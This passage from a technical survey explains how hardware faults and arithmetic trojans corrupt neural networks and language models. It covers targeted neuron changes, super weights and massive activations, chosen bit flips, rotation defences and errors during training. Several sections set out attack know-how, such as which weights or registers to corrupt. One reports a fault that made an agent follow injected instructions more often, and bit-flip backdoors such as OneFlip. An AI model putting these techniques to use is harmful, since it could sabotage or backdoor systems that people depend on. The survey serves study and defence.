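The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in every layer. The paper's best-known figure is 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth MNIST layer, or about two of 5,880. According to the abstract, altering that many was enough to make the network output a chosen class, but the detailed results list the figure under untargeted attacks. The targeted attack needed 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

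Random images were often easier triggers than real ones. In the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, a targeted attack changed about 30 neurons for a random image and 266 for a real one. Training pushes the logits apart for real images, so random images probably have smaller gaps between them.

Bounded neurons made the attack harder, as in the example above. With random images and a target class, the attack on the fifth MNIST layer changed about 89 neurons in the tanh network and 5 in the ReLU network. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 47 and 3. Some of this difference may arise because the tanh and ReLU networks learn different weights.

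Clements and Lao ran all of this in TensorFlow, a software library, and built no circuit, though they sketched two designs as block diagrams. One switches between the genuine output and a false one, and the other alters the inside of an operation such as a multiplication. They therefore counted neurons but did not estimate how many gates the trojan would need. No prediction on the test data changed, which is unsurprising because the trigger was built from the internal values of one particular input. The paper also doesn't report how much each neuron's value changed, and a ReLU neuron's value can go far outside its normal range.

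The counts are also not true minimums, and a better search might find smaller ones. A targeted attack on the last layer should never need to change two or three logits, because raising the target's own logit far enough always works. In the second and fourth MNIST layers, the targeted attack changed fewer neurons than the untargeted one, even though any targeted success is also an untargeted success. Perhaps this happened because only the targeted version could lower neuron values.

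### Why later layers need fewer changes

Each neuron in the last layer is a logit, and each of the 150 or 180 neurons in the layer before it feeds every logit directly. A neuron in the first layer depends on only a small patch of the image. With 3-by-3 filters, its value affects at most nine positions in each channel of the next layer, and pooling may then discard the effect. The network combines thousands of such values, so an attacker usually has to change many of them to outweigh the rest.

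A single neuron in an early layer can change a network's answer if its error is large and lasts. In the card-recognition network from *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, one first-layer neuron that fired constantly made the network always output "hearts".

Early layers can also be the best target when the attacker corrupts weights instead of activations. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network applies each filter at 900 positions, so one wrong weight can alter 900 output values for every image.

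In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reversed the signs of a few weights in each of 48 ImageNet classifiers. Without needing any images, they picked the largest weights in the first ten layers. They took at most one per filter because a second reversal in the same filter can partly cancel the effect of the first.

Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of stored weights. Reversing two removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. In ShuffleNetV2, a smaller one, reversing a single weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while reversing one in the last ten removed 0.01%. A trojan that reversed the sign of the same weights' products would give the same wrong sums, but it would first have to distinguish those weights from all the others that pass through the multiplier.

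### Why a particular wrong answer costs more

For a network with no nonlinear steps, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that the smallest total change that makes class k tie with the leading class t is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the vector Jₖ − Jₜ. Total change here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An untargeted attack can aim for any wrong class, so it needs only the smallest such change over all the wrong classes.

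In the cat example, changing the answer to dog takes a total change of 1.2 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.8. A total change of 7.0 would bring truck level with cat, but dog would then be ahead of both. Making truck the answer takes about 7.4, four times as much as for dog.

A payload that can't control the size and direction of its errors may not be able to make the network give a chosen wrong answer, as in the logic-locking attack by Xu and colleagues. But in the last layer, choosing the answer takes no extra wrong values. Ahmed and colleagues only had to choose which logit to raise.

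### How well do networks tolerate random errors?

Engineers have long studied how random bit flips, from radiation and other sources, affect accelerators, and single flips seldom change an answer. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected nearly 42 million random bit-flip faults into ten int8 classifiers running on ImageNet images, some in a circuit-level simulation of an 8-by-8 output-stationary array and the rest in software alone. On average, 0.55% of the circuit-level faults changed the network's top answer, ranging from 0.11% in the least vulnerable model to 1.00% in the most vulnerable.

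In tests that flipped bits only in software variables, 2.98% of the flips changed the network's answer. These tests leave out errors that the hardware masks, such as a wrong weight multiplied by a zero activation. Studies that inject errors only in software can therefore make networks look several times more fragile than they are.

The risk depends heavily on which register the fault hits. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an int8 weight-stationary array. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the answer. The 32-bit accumulators were the most vulnerable registers, because they can hold much larger errors and keep their values for longer. The highest share of accumulator flips that changed the answer varied by network:

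| Network | Accuracy without faults | Highest share of accumulator flips that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | up to 30% |

Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference between the two LeNets mainly to the second network's lower accuracy, which leaves smaller margins. Yayla and Kumar tested the link between margins and errors more directly by training networks to keep their logits further apart. With 1% of the weight bits flipped, a 4-bit clothing-recognition network trained this way was 15.32 percentage points more accurate than one trained in the usual way. Making the margins too large often reduced accuracy when there were no faults.

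The damage also depends on the number format. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four ImageNet classifiers. With the 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point versions, a single pulse wiped out almost all accuracy, mainly because corrupted exponents produced "not a number" codes. The int8 version of VGG-11, the most resistant network, was still about 70% accurate. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks the formats in the same order by calculation, and Huang and colleagues found that integers were also the most tolerant format in language models.

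*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the top exponent bit was 0 in every floating-point weight it examined, so flipping that bit always makes the weight enormously larger.

Block floating point, a newer format, gives each block of numbers one shared exponent. If an error raises this exponent by 4, every number in the block becomes 16 times as large. In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into accelerators that use the format. The models performed normally when fewer than about one bit in a billion was faulty per run, but deteriorated quickly at higher rates. Errors in high-order mantissa bits were also dangerous, because the circuit shifts and rescales each sum according to its leading zeros.

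Results by layer are less consistent. *SPINE* (2026) cites earlier work in which resilience varied widely with the layer, the type of fault and its location. In *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020), the last layer was the most critical because errors there act directly on the output. Among the other layers, the first ones tended to be more critical than the deeper ones.

Networks also have a limited tolerance for permanent faults. In 2018 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, four faulty multiply-accumulate units (MACs) nearly halved a speech recogniser's accuracy.

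### Chosen errors are different

An attacker can choose errors that add up, whereas random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a layer has 5,880 neurons, and changing any one of them by a fixed amount moves the gap between the top two logits up or down by s. If the attacker picks the direction of each change, the gap can move by 5,880 × s. With random directions, it typically moves by only about √5,880 × s, or 77 × s, so random changes would have to be about 77 times as large to move the gap as far.

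Fawzi and colleagues proved a more general version for changes to an input image. If the boundaries between classes are nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that can alter the network's answer, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet classifier, √d is about 400. The same result should hold for changes to a hidden layer if the rest of the network responds almost linearly to them.

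If an attacker can choose changes only within a random 1% of the possible directions, the smallest harmful change is predicted to be just 10 times larger than with full freedom. In tests on four classifiers, the average was within 10% of this prediction. Fairly small errors might therefore be enough for a trojan that could reach only a small part of a layer, if the attacker could choose them well.

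Attackers can also avoid the many places where an error has no effect. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, studied six networks with 8-bit weights and 32-bit offsets. The offsets are a tiny share of each network, so a random bit flip almost always hits a weight. In ResNet18, the median loss of accuracy from one random flip was zero for the 8-bit weights and 75 percentage points for the 32-bit values. Galil and colleagues found that many classifiers tolerated up to 100,000 random sign reversals, but that two well-chosen ones could ruin ResNet-50.

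Even at the low rate of 0.55% found by Tonetto and colleagues, about one random flip in 180 changed the network's answer. An attacker who knew the model and could repeat the simulation would need only about 180 tries to find a harmful flip for an image of average vulnerability. Reproducing that flip in a real chip would be harder, because the trojan would have to hit the right register in the right clock cycle.

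Random-fault studies are more informative about an attacker who doesn't know the model, because that attacker can't compute the Jacobian. These studies still understate the threat, since even this attacker can choose a high-order bit and repeat the error on every run.

### What ReLU, pooling and saturation can hide

Max pooling can mask an error, as ReLU does when a sum stays negative. It keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. If these are 3, 7, 2 and 5, it selects 7, and changing the 5 to 0 or 6 makes no difference, but changing it to 9 does. Both operations therefore hide many small or downward errors but let large upward ones through. They offer little protection against the method of Clements and Lao. If small changes to a neuron don't affect the logits, its Jacobian entries are zero and it gets a low score, so the method is unlikely to select it.

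Saturation, which cuts off values beyond a fixed limit, can also restrict the errors that an attacker chooses. The best evidence is that the attack needed more neurons in the tanh networks. Converting 32-bit sums to 8 bits limits large errors in the same way.

Adding further limits may not help much. Abumandour and colleagues found that restricting the range of activations did not protect their int8 networks from corrupted offsets, because int8 arithmetic already clips values at nearly the same points. A wrong offset can push a whole channel to its limit on every image, and together those values can outweigh the margin. Errors in the logits don't pass through a ReLU or pooling step, so the margin is usually the only protection against them.

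## Why do a few numbers matter so much in language models?

Most random bit flips do little harm to a language model, but one error in the wrong place can turn its output into nonsense. Much of the difference comes from a few unusually large numbers that form inside the model during training.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. Every attention or feed-forward block reads a normalized copy of the vector and adds its result to the original. Some channels, called outlier features, hold large values for many tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel first reported them in GPT-2 in 2021, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

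In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described a more extreme case, the massive activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives the 2024 definition as a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median of its layer. These values appeared in a few fixed channels, mostly on the first token or on punctuation, and hardly changed with the text. They acted as a constant offset in attention. When Sun's team gave the attention layers an explicit trainable offset, massive activations didn't form.

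Later that year, Mengxia Yu and colleagues traced the spikes to individual parameters, which they named super weights. Removing a super weight can raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude.

Attention has a matching oddity. Many heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, give most of their weight to one token, usually the first, even when it has little to do with the text. This token is called an attention sink.

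### From a large weight to a spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these phenomena connect in Llama, Qwen and similar models. The spike starts in a feed-forward block, which has three weight matrices:

1. The "gate" and "up" matrices each turn the token's normalized vector into a longer list of sums.
2. The block applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to the gate list.
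3. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
4. The "down" matrix turns the products back into a vector of the original length.

Suppose the gate and up sums for one entry both respond to the same pattern in the input. When the pattern has strength 1, the sums are 2 and 3. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, so the product is 5.3, and multiplying by a down weight of 2 gives about 11. When the pattern has strength 10, the sums are 20 and 30, SiLU leaves the 20 almost unchanged, and the output is 1,200, more than a hundred times larger for a tenfold increase in the input.

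In this example, the down weight of 2 corresponds to the super weight. It multiplies an input of 600, so an error in the weight or the product changes the token's vector by hundreds. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found exceptionally large down weights where the gate and up weights were nearly parallel. All the spike channels responded to almost the same input pattern, so they rose together in nearly fixed proportions.

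The first token almost always matches the pattern. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same matrix to it in every prompt, which pushes its vector towards the pattern. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce spikes, because they attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads.

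The spike then stays in the token's vector, because later blocks add to the vector rather than overwrite it. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears in the feed-forward block of the second layer. Most later blocks change these channels by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, until a block near the end adds roughly the opposite values and cancels it.

### From a spike to an attention sink

Normalization makes all spiked tokens look alike. Suppose two channels in a vector of 4,096 numbers hold 2,000 and 1,000, and the rest are around 1 or −1. The vector's root mean square is about 35, so normalization reduces the two large values to 57 and 29 and the others to about ±0.03. Another token with the same spikes but completely different small values would give nearly the same result, with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

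Each attention head computes a key from this vector, so spiked tokens have nearly the same key in every prompt. If a head's queries match that key well, the token gets a high score from almost every later token. If its score were 8 and each of 100 other tokens scored 0, it would receive 97% of the attention. This can be useful because softmax weights always add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head.

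Sinks can, however, form without large spikes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models of different designs from scratch and measured each model's largest activation, perplexity and "sink ratio" (how common sinks are).

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
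| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function in place of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

All four models predict text about equally well, so massive activations are a side effect of common design choices. A developer could train a good model without them, and that model might also tolerate hardware faults better, though only fault-injection tests could show this.

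### Where the accounts of 2026 disagree

In March, Sun and colleagues attributed the spikes to one or two early blocks, for example two feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-7B. In May, Shi and colleagues argued that the spikes start in a single layer in each model they examined, and attributed them partly to the normalization step just before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, this step's learned scaling factors amplified the first token far more than other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplified it much further.

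Part of this disagreement comes from where the scaling factors are counted. Sun and colleagues merge them with the matrix that follows, which is mathematically equivalent to applying them separately. In a chip, however, a separate normalization unit may do the scaling, so it matters which circuit does the amplifying.

Shi and colleagues also tried weakening the sinks by masking some of the channels that enter the attention layers. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.77% to 54.32%. The gain is small, but it suggests that full-strength sinks are not ideal for the model.

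Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel controls whether a spike, or massive activation, appears. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is channel 894. In one example, this channel's value was 8.8 for the first token, while that token's other channels were all below 2 in size. The output spikes in this model reach about 400.

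To test whether the channel caused the spikes, Mao and colleagues fed random vectors into the block. A spike appeared when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. They confirmed that such a channel exists in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They object to one assumption in the March account, that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for spiked tokens. This was roughly true in only one of their six models. In their derivation, SiLU passes some entries and blocks others, depending on the signs of the gate weights. The output still grows with the square of the input, so both accounts give the same reason for the size of the spikes. The accounts differ on whether the trigger is a pattern across many channels or a single channel, although a pattern that lies almost entirely in one channel would fit both.

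Chance seems to determine which channel ends up with the spike, according to a study by McClendon and colleagues, also from October. Three copies of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, had no overlap in their three largest spike channels. Within one run, the largest spike channels were set after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps and did not change afterward.

They also found that weight decay, a standard training setting that steadily shrinks all weights, limits how large the spikes grow. The peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. In the March experiments, the largest activation likewise rose from 3,818 to 12,275 without weight decay.

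### Are there super weights in every model?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, published in July, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) took five models and zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. The table gives each model's perplexity, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

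| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | too large to measure | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | too large to measure | 80.8% | 25.1% |

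The positions don't depend on the prompt. The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 random passages of text.

Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy hardly at all. A weight's size alone is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them had almost no effect.

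The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that some language models have no super weights. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for activation spikes, a method nobody applied to these five models. One of the five is Llama-3.1-8B, a close successor to the Llama-3-8B that collapsed, so the size test may have missed its super weights.

Smaller changes to these weights can also harm a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top 100 super weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 25.30%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once.

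### When a wrong weight meets a large input

A wrong weight changes a sum by the input times the change in the weight, so the error is largest when the input is large. A wrong product can cause the same error, so experiments on corrupted memory are also useful evidence about arithmetic trojans.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, studied this effect in 8-bit models. They flipped random weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. In most of 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but in 26 it exceeded 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

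In representative failures, some individual flips caused the collapse on their own. The affected weights all multiplied the same input, channel 706, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a flip changes a weight by 0.5, the sum changes by about 3 when that weight multiplies channel 706, but usually by no more than 0.1 when it multiplies a neighbour.

Liu and Chen verified one such flip in each of three models:

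| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Peak value of the input channel | Rank of the channel by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens would have a perplexity of 152,064. The damaged model had a higher perplexity, so it often assigned high probability to wrong tokens.

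Other attacks on stored weights have had similar effects. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) cites one that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B from 67.3% to zero with three bit flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall from 73.5% to zero after one flip. In all these cases, the attackers or researchers searched for the most harmful bits, so we can infer little from the results about typical faults.

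### Could an arithmetic trojan use this?

A multiplier that drops every product of a super weight has the same effect as setting that weight to zero. To reproduce the collapse of Mistral-7B, a trojan would only need to drop the products of one weight out of about seven billion.

A processing element receives almost no information about which of the model's weights it holds, so a Trojan's success would depend on where the compiler places the model. Suppose a 256-by-256 weight-stationary array processes a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in order. Each weight is loaded into only one of the 65,536 cells. An outlier feature is easier to hit because its values travel along a whole row of 256 cells, which is 1/256 of the array. A tampered cell in that row would corrupt the outlier's contribution to 16 of the 4,096 outputs. In an output-stationary array, every cell that computes part of the result processes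 every input channel, including the outlier.

An attacker who designs a chip in advance can't hard-wire the spike channels, because they depend on the random seed of a model that may not exist yet. A circuit that reads exponents, as in HAMLOCK, could recognise a massive activation by its size. But almost every first token produces one, so this trigger would fire on nearly every prompt, including the owner's tests.

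Errors also differ in how long they last. A corrupted weight affects every token until someone reloads the model, while a single wrong product affects one pass. Huang and colleagues compared the two in three language models, flipping one random bit per trial. Average accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, was 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with a flip in a value computed while the model processed the prompt, and 38.23% with a flip in a weight.

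A brief error at a critical moment can do more harm than a lasting one. On multiple-choice science questions, where the first output token is the answer, a wrong computed value at that token lowered average accuracy from 76.31% to 73.41%, while a wrong weight lowered it only to 75.82%. Arithmetic errors can also have lasting effects. A trojan that stays on is as persistent as a wrong weight, and even one wrong product while the model reads the prompt can affect later tokens, because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one.

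The closest test of faulty arithmetic comes from robotics. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a language model plans and a smaller network controls each movement. It injects errors of the kind that low voltage causes in an int8 systolic array, mostly in an agent that plays Minecraft. Both networks tolerated error rates up to about one bit in ten million. As the rate rose further, the planner failed much sooner than the controller. The paper attributes this to the planner's activation outliers combined with the normalization that follows them, so the weakness isn't limited to errors in memory.

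### Breaking a model and steering it

An attacker can break a model by corrupting its massive activations, but has much less control over what the model does instead. A massive activation is nearly the same for every prompt, so corrupting it affects all prompts in a similar way rather than pushing the logits towards a chosen answer.

Random faults mostly cause breakdowns too. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested three models as tool-using agents. In each of more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two bits in one random weight. On smart-home commands, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while its average output grew by 51%. The main cause was "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit.

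In a test with several steps per task, no agent recovered from a token storm. Agents recovered from between 3% and 26% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model, usually because they noticed that nothing had happened or compared the call with the tool's specification.

A few faults were harder to spot. The agent wrote fluently and called its tools correctly, but it misread a number, changed a transaction without reason or reported a problem to the wrong person. Faults could also weaken security. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had made an agent obey instructions hidden in its input and applied it to the whole test set. This raised the success rate of such attacks from 31% to 43%, while performance on normal tasks stayed about the same. In one group of tests, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 92%.

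This shows that a single corrupted weight can make a model less safe without breaking it. But this fault was chosen because it had already caused one failure, and random faults changed the success rate by less than two percentage points on average. The average rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly in the two other models.

Yan and colleagues claim that one chosen bit flip can turn a model malicious, even making it call for the extermination of humanity. In their tests, 91.2% of outputs in this category got past the model's safety barriers. But the average accuracy of these models was only 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. The owner of a model this badly damaged would soon notice that something was wrong.

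Liu and Chen cite two attacks that achieved more control. OneFlip plants a hidden backdoor with a single bit flip, and Flip-Agent changes which tools an agent calls. In both, the attacker chooses which bits to flip for a particular model, which would not be possible with an arithmetic trojan built before the model.

Collapse is usually easy to notice, but some tests can miss it. After losing two super weights, OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, although its perplexity had risen more than 4,000 times. Someone who checked only multiple-choice answers might think the model was just poor, but a single paragraph of generated text would reveal the damage. An attacker who wants a sudden outage at a chosen moment may not mind being noticed.

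### Spreading the outliers by rotation

If a few inputs make errors dangerous, one remedy is to spread their values over many channels. An orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, can do this. Because Q times its transpose Qᵀ is the identity matrix,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

so a layer with rotated inputs and matching rotated weights gives the same result, apart from rounding.

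The inputs (6, 0.2) and weights (0.5, 1) have a sum of products of 3.2. A mixing step replaces each pair (a, b) with (a + b, a − b) divided by √2. The inputs become (4.38, 4.10) and the weights (1.06, −0.35), and the sum is still 3.2. Before mixing, an error of 0.5 in the first weight changed the sum by 3, and the same error in the second changed it by 0.1. After mixing, the changes are 2.2 and 2.1, so the largest change has shrunk but the smallest has grown. The largest change shrinks much more when there are more channels, because a value of 6 spread evenly over 512 channels adds only about 0.27 to each.

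Liu and Chen's method measures the channels on sample text and mixes the largest ones most widely. They tested it on eight language models:

- **Random flips.** With 3 in 10,000 weight bits flipped, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B exceeded 100 in 3.4% of 1,000 trials without protection and in none with it. The worst perplexity fell from about 32,500 to 8.43.
- **Chosen flips.** An attacker who searched for harmful bits needed 2 to 18 flips to push an unprotected model's perplexity above 100. With rotation, OPT-125M lasted until the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B until the 99th. The other six stayed below 100 after 100 flips.
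- **Repeating a known attack.** Reproducing the three single-flip failures in the rotated models took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. Another attack might need fewer.

QuaRot, an existing rotation method for compressing models, did about as well on the larger models and less well on the three smallest. Liu and Chen also tested the same amount of mixing with channels assigned at random. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was about 181,000 with random assignment, compared with 5.31 when the largest channels got the most mixing. This is strong evidence that the outliers cause the fragility.

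The overhead is moderate. In four models on an Nvidia H200, storage grew by less than 0.6%. Processing a prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer, and generating each token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer.

Xie and colleagues also rotate the planner's weights, and they add a circuit that clears abnormally large results and a scheme that adjusts the controller's voltage. Together, the three techniques cut the energy used for computing by 40.6% on average without reducing task performance, even though the chip ran at voltages that cause arithmetic errors.

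Against a trojan, rotation would help only with errors that grow with the input, such as dropped products or altered weights, and not with payloads that add a constant to the accumulator or flip one of its high bits. Liu and Chen's method also leaves the normalization parameters unprotected, and the chip must rotate the activations itself, possibly with the tampered circuits.

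## Could a trojan corrupt a model while it is being trained?

Most of the attacks described so far act while a finished model runs, so moving the model to clean chips would stop them. Training uses the same kinds of multipliers and adders, but an error during training can end up in the weights, which stay wrong on any chip that later runs the model.

No one seems to have published an arithmetic-unit trojan that attacks training. The nearest evidence comes from rounding problems, faulty machines and simulated faults.

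### The arithmetic of a training step

Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times:

1. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.
2. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which give the effect of each weight on the loss.
3. Large jobs split the batch over many chips, each with its own copy of the model. The chips then average their gradients.
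4. A program called the optimizer moves each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

For a layer that computes Y = XW, the backward pass needs two more matrix products. If G holds the gradients for the outputs, the gradients for the weights are XᵀG, and the gradients for the inputs, which the layer below needs, are GWᵀ. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run in which the Chinese company DeepSeek computed all three products in 8-bit floating point.

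In the first worked example, the weights 5 and 7 turned the input rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) into 19 and 43. Suppose the gradients for these two outputs are 0.1 and −0.2. The gradient for the first weight is then 1×0.1 + 3×(−0.2) = −0.5, and for the second it is 2×0.1 + 4×(−0.2) = −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the optimizer subtracts 0.01 times each gradient from its weight, so the weights become 5.005 and 7.006.

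### Rounding and lost additions

Changes this small can disappear when the hardware rounds the result. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule rounds to the nearest number and, in a tie, picks the one whose last bit is 0, which here is 256. A bfloat16 sum that added 1 a thousand times would therefore stop at 256. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.031 apart, so 5.005 and 7.006 would round back to 5 and 7, and the network would learn nothing from the step.

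DeepSeek avoided this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. Since 5.005 is 16% of the way from 5 to 5.031, it would round up 16% of the time. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) used this method to train language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters entirely in bfloat16, and got slightly better results than with 32-bit master weights. Every copy of the model has to use the same random numbers for the update, or their weights will diverge.

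The random numbers must also be unbiased. In *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025) studied circuits that use only a few random bits to reduce the work of rounding. Three bits give eight equally likely values from 0 to 7/8, which average 7/16 instead of 1/2. The simplest circuit therefore rounds up too rarely, and its results are too small by up to 1/16 of a rounding step on average.

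Researchers simulated this biased rounding circuit while training a small language model on Shakespeare with 8-bit weights. The loss fell at first and then rose rapidly. Learning stalled with rounding to nearest, but two corrected versions of the circuit converged. The biased circuit also failed on a model with 350 million parameters. Almost all current hardware uses enough random bits to avoid the problem. A trojan would need only a very small payload to bring it back, but would work only on someone who trains with such low-precision weights and keeps no higher-precision master copy.

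### Why bias matters more than noise

Suppose faulty arithmetic adds an error with mean m and standard deviation s to a weight at every training step. After T steps, the constant part of the error adds up to Tm. The random parts partly cancel, and if they are independent, their total is typically s√T. The ratio of the constant total to the random total is (m/s)√T, which grows with the length of the run.

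If m is only a hundredth of s, the totals are:

| Steps | Total from the bias | Typical total from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 s | 10 s |
| 10,000 | 100 s | 100 s |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 s | 1,000 s |

After a million steps, the bias is ten times larger than the noise, although nobody could have seen it in a single step.

Training partly corrects both kinds of error. If a weight drifts and the loss rises, the next gradients push it back. With a constant error m in the gradient, a weight settles where this push balances the error. If the push grows by h for each unit of drift, the weight ends up m/h from its best value. The drift is therefore largest for weights with a small h, which hardly affect the loss. Such drift does little harm on the training data, but it could matter for inputs that the training data rarely covers.

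A trojan's effect on training also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. If a trojan made every gradient 5% too large, Adam would cancel the error almost exactly, but it wouldn't cancel a constant added to the gradient.

Averaging over N chips dilutes errors, unless every chip makes the same one:

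| | Constant error m | Independent random errors of size s |
|---|---|---|
| One bad chip | m/N | s/N |
| All N chips bad | m | s/√N |

In a job with 10,000 chips, a constant error on one chip shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its size. If a foundry or designer put the same payload into every chip, the constant error would keep its full size while random errors shrank to a hundredth. With m again equal to s/100, the bias would be 1,000 times the noise after a million steps. Manufacturing defects differ from chip to chip and don't add up like this, so experience with defects may understate what a trojan could do.

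Dilution also fails against enormous values, because infinity divided by 10,000 is still infinity.

### FlashAttention and biased rounding

The best example of bias in real training involves chips that worked as specified. FlashAttention is a widely used algorithm that computes attention in blocks to save memory. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained with it in bfloat16 could learn normally for thousands of steps before the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao reproduced this failure with a 12-layer GPT-2 on four Nvidia A100 GPUs and found the cause (*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, 2025).

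Softmax subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, so the attention layer multiplies the value vector of a token with that score by exactly 1 before adding it to the others. The errors arose when several tokens tied for the highest score and their values in some channels were mostly negative. Adding two such values often gave a sum that needed one more bit than bfloat16 can store, and rounding tended to make it too negative. In one addition, the chip stored −4.704 as −4.719.

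The backward pass multiplies this output by its gradient. In the affected channels the gradient was mostly negative too, so the resulting error was repeatedly positive. This error pushed the attention query weights in nearly the same direction for different tokens and steps, and the weights grew until training collapsed.

Several tests support this account. Using FlashAttention in the second layer alone was enough to cause the failure, and computing one matrix product of that layer in 32 bits prevented it. Qiu and Yao then shifted the scores slightly whenever there was a tie, so that no factor was exactly 1. The shift doesn't change the result of softmax in exact arithmetic, but with it the small GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps and a larger one for 100,000.

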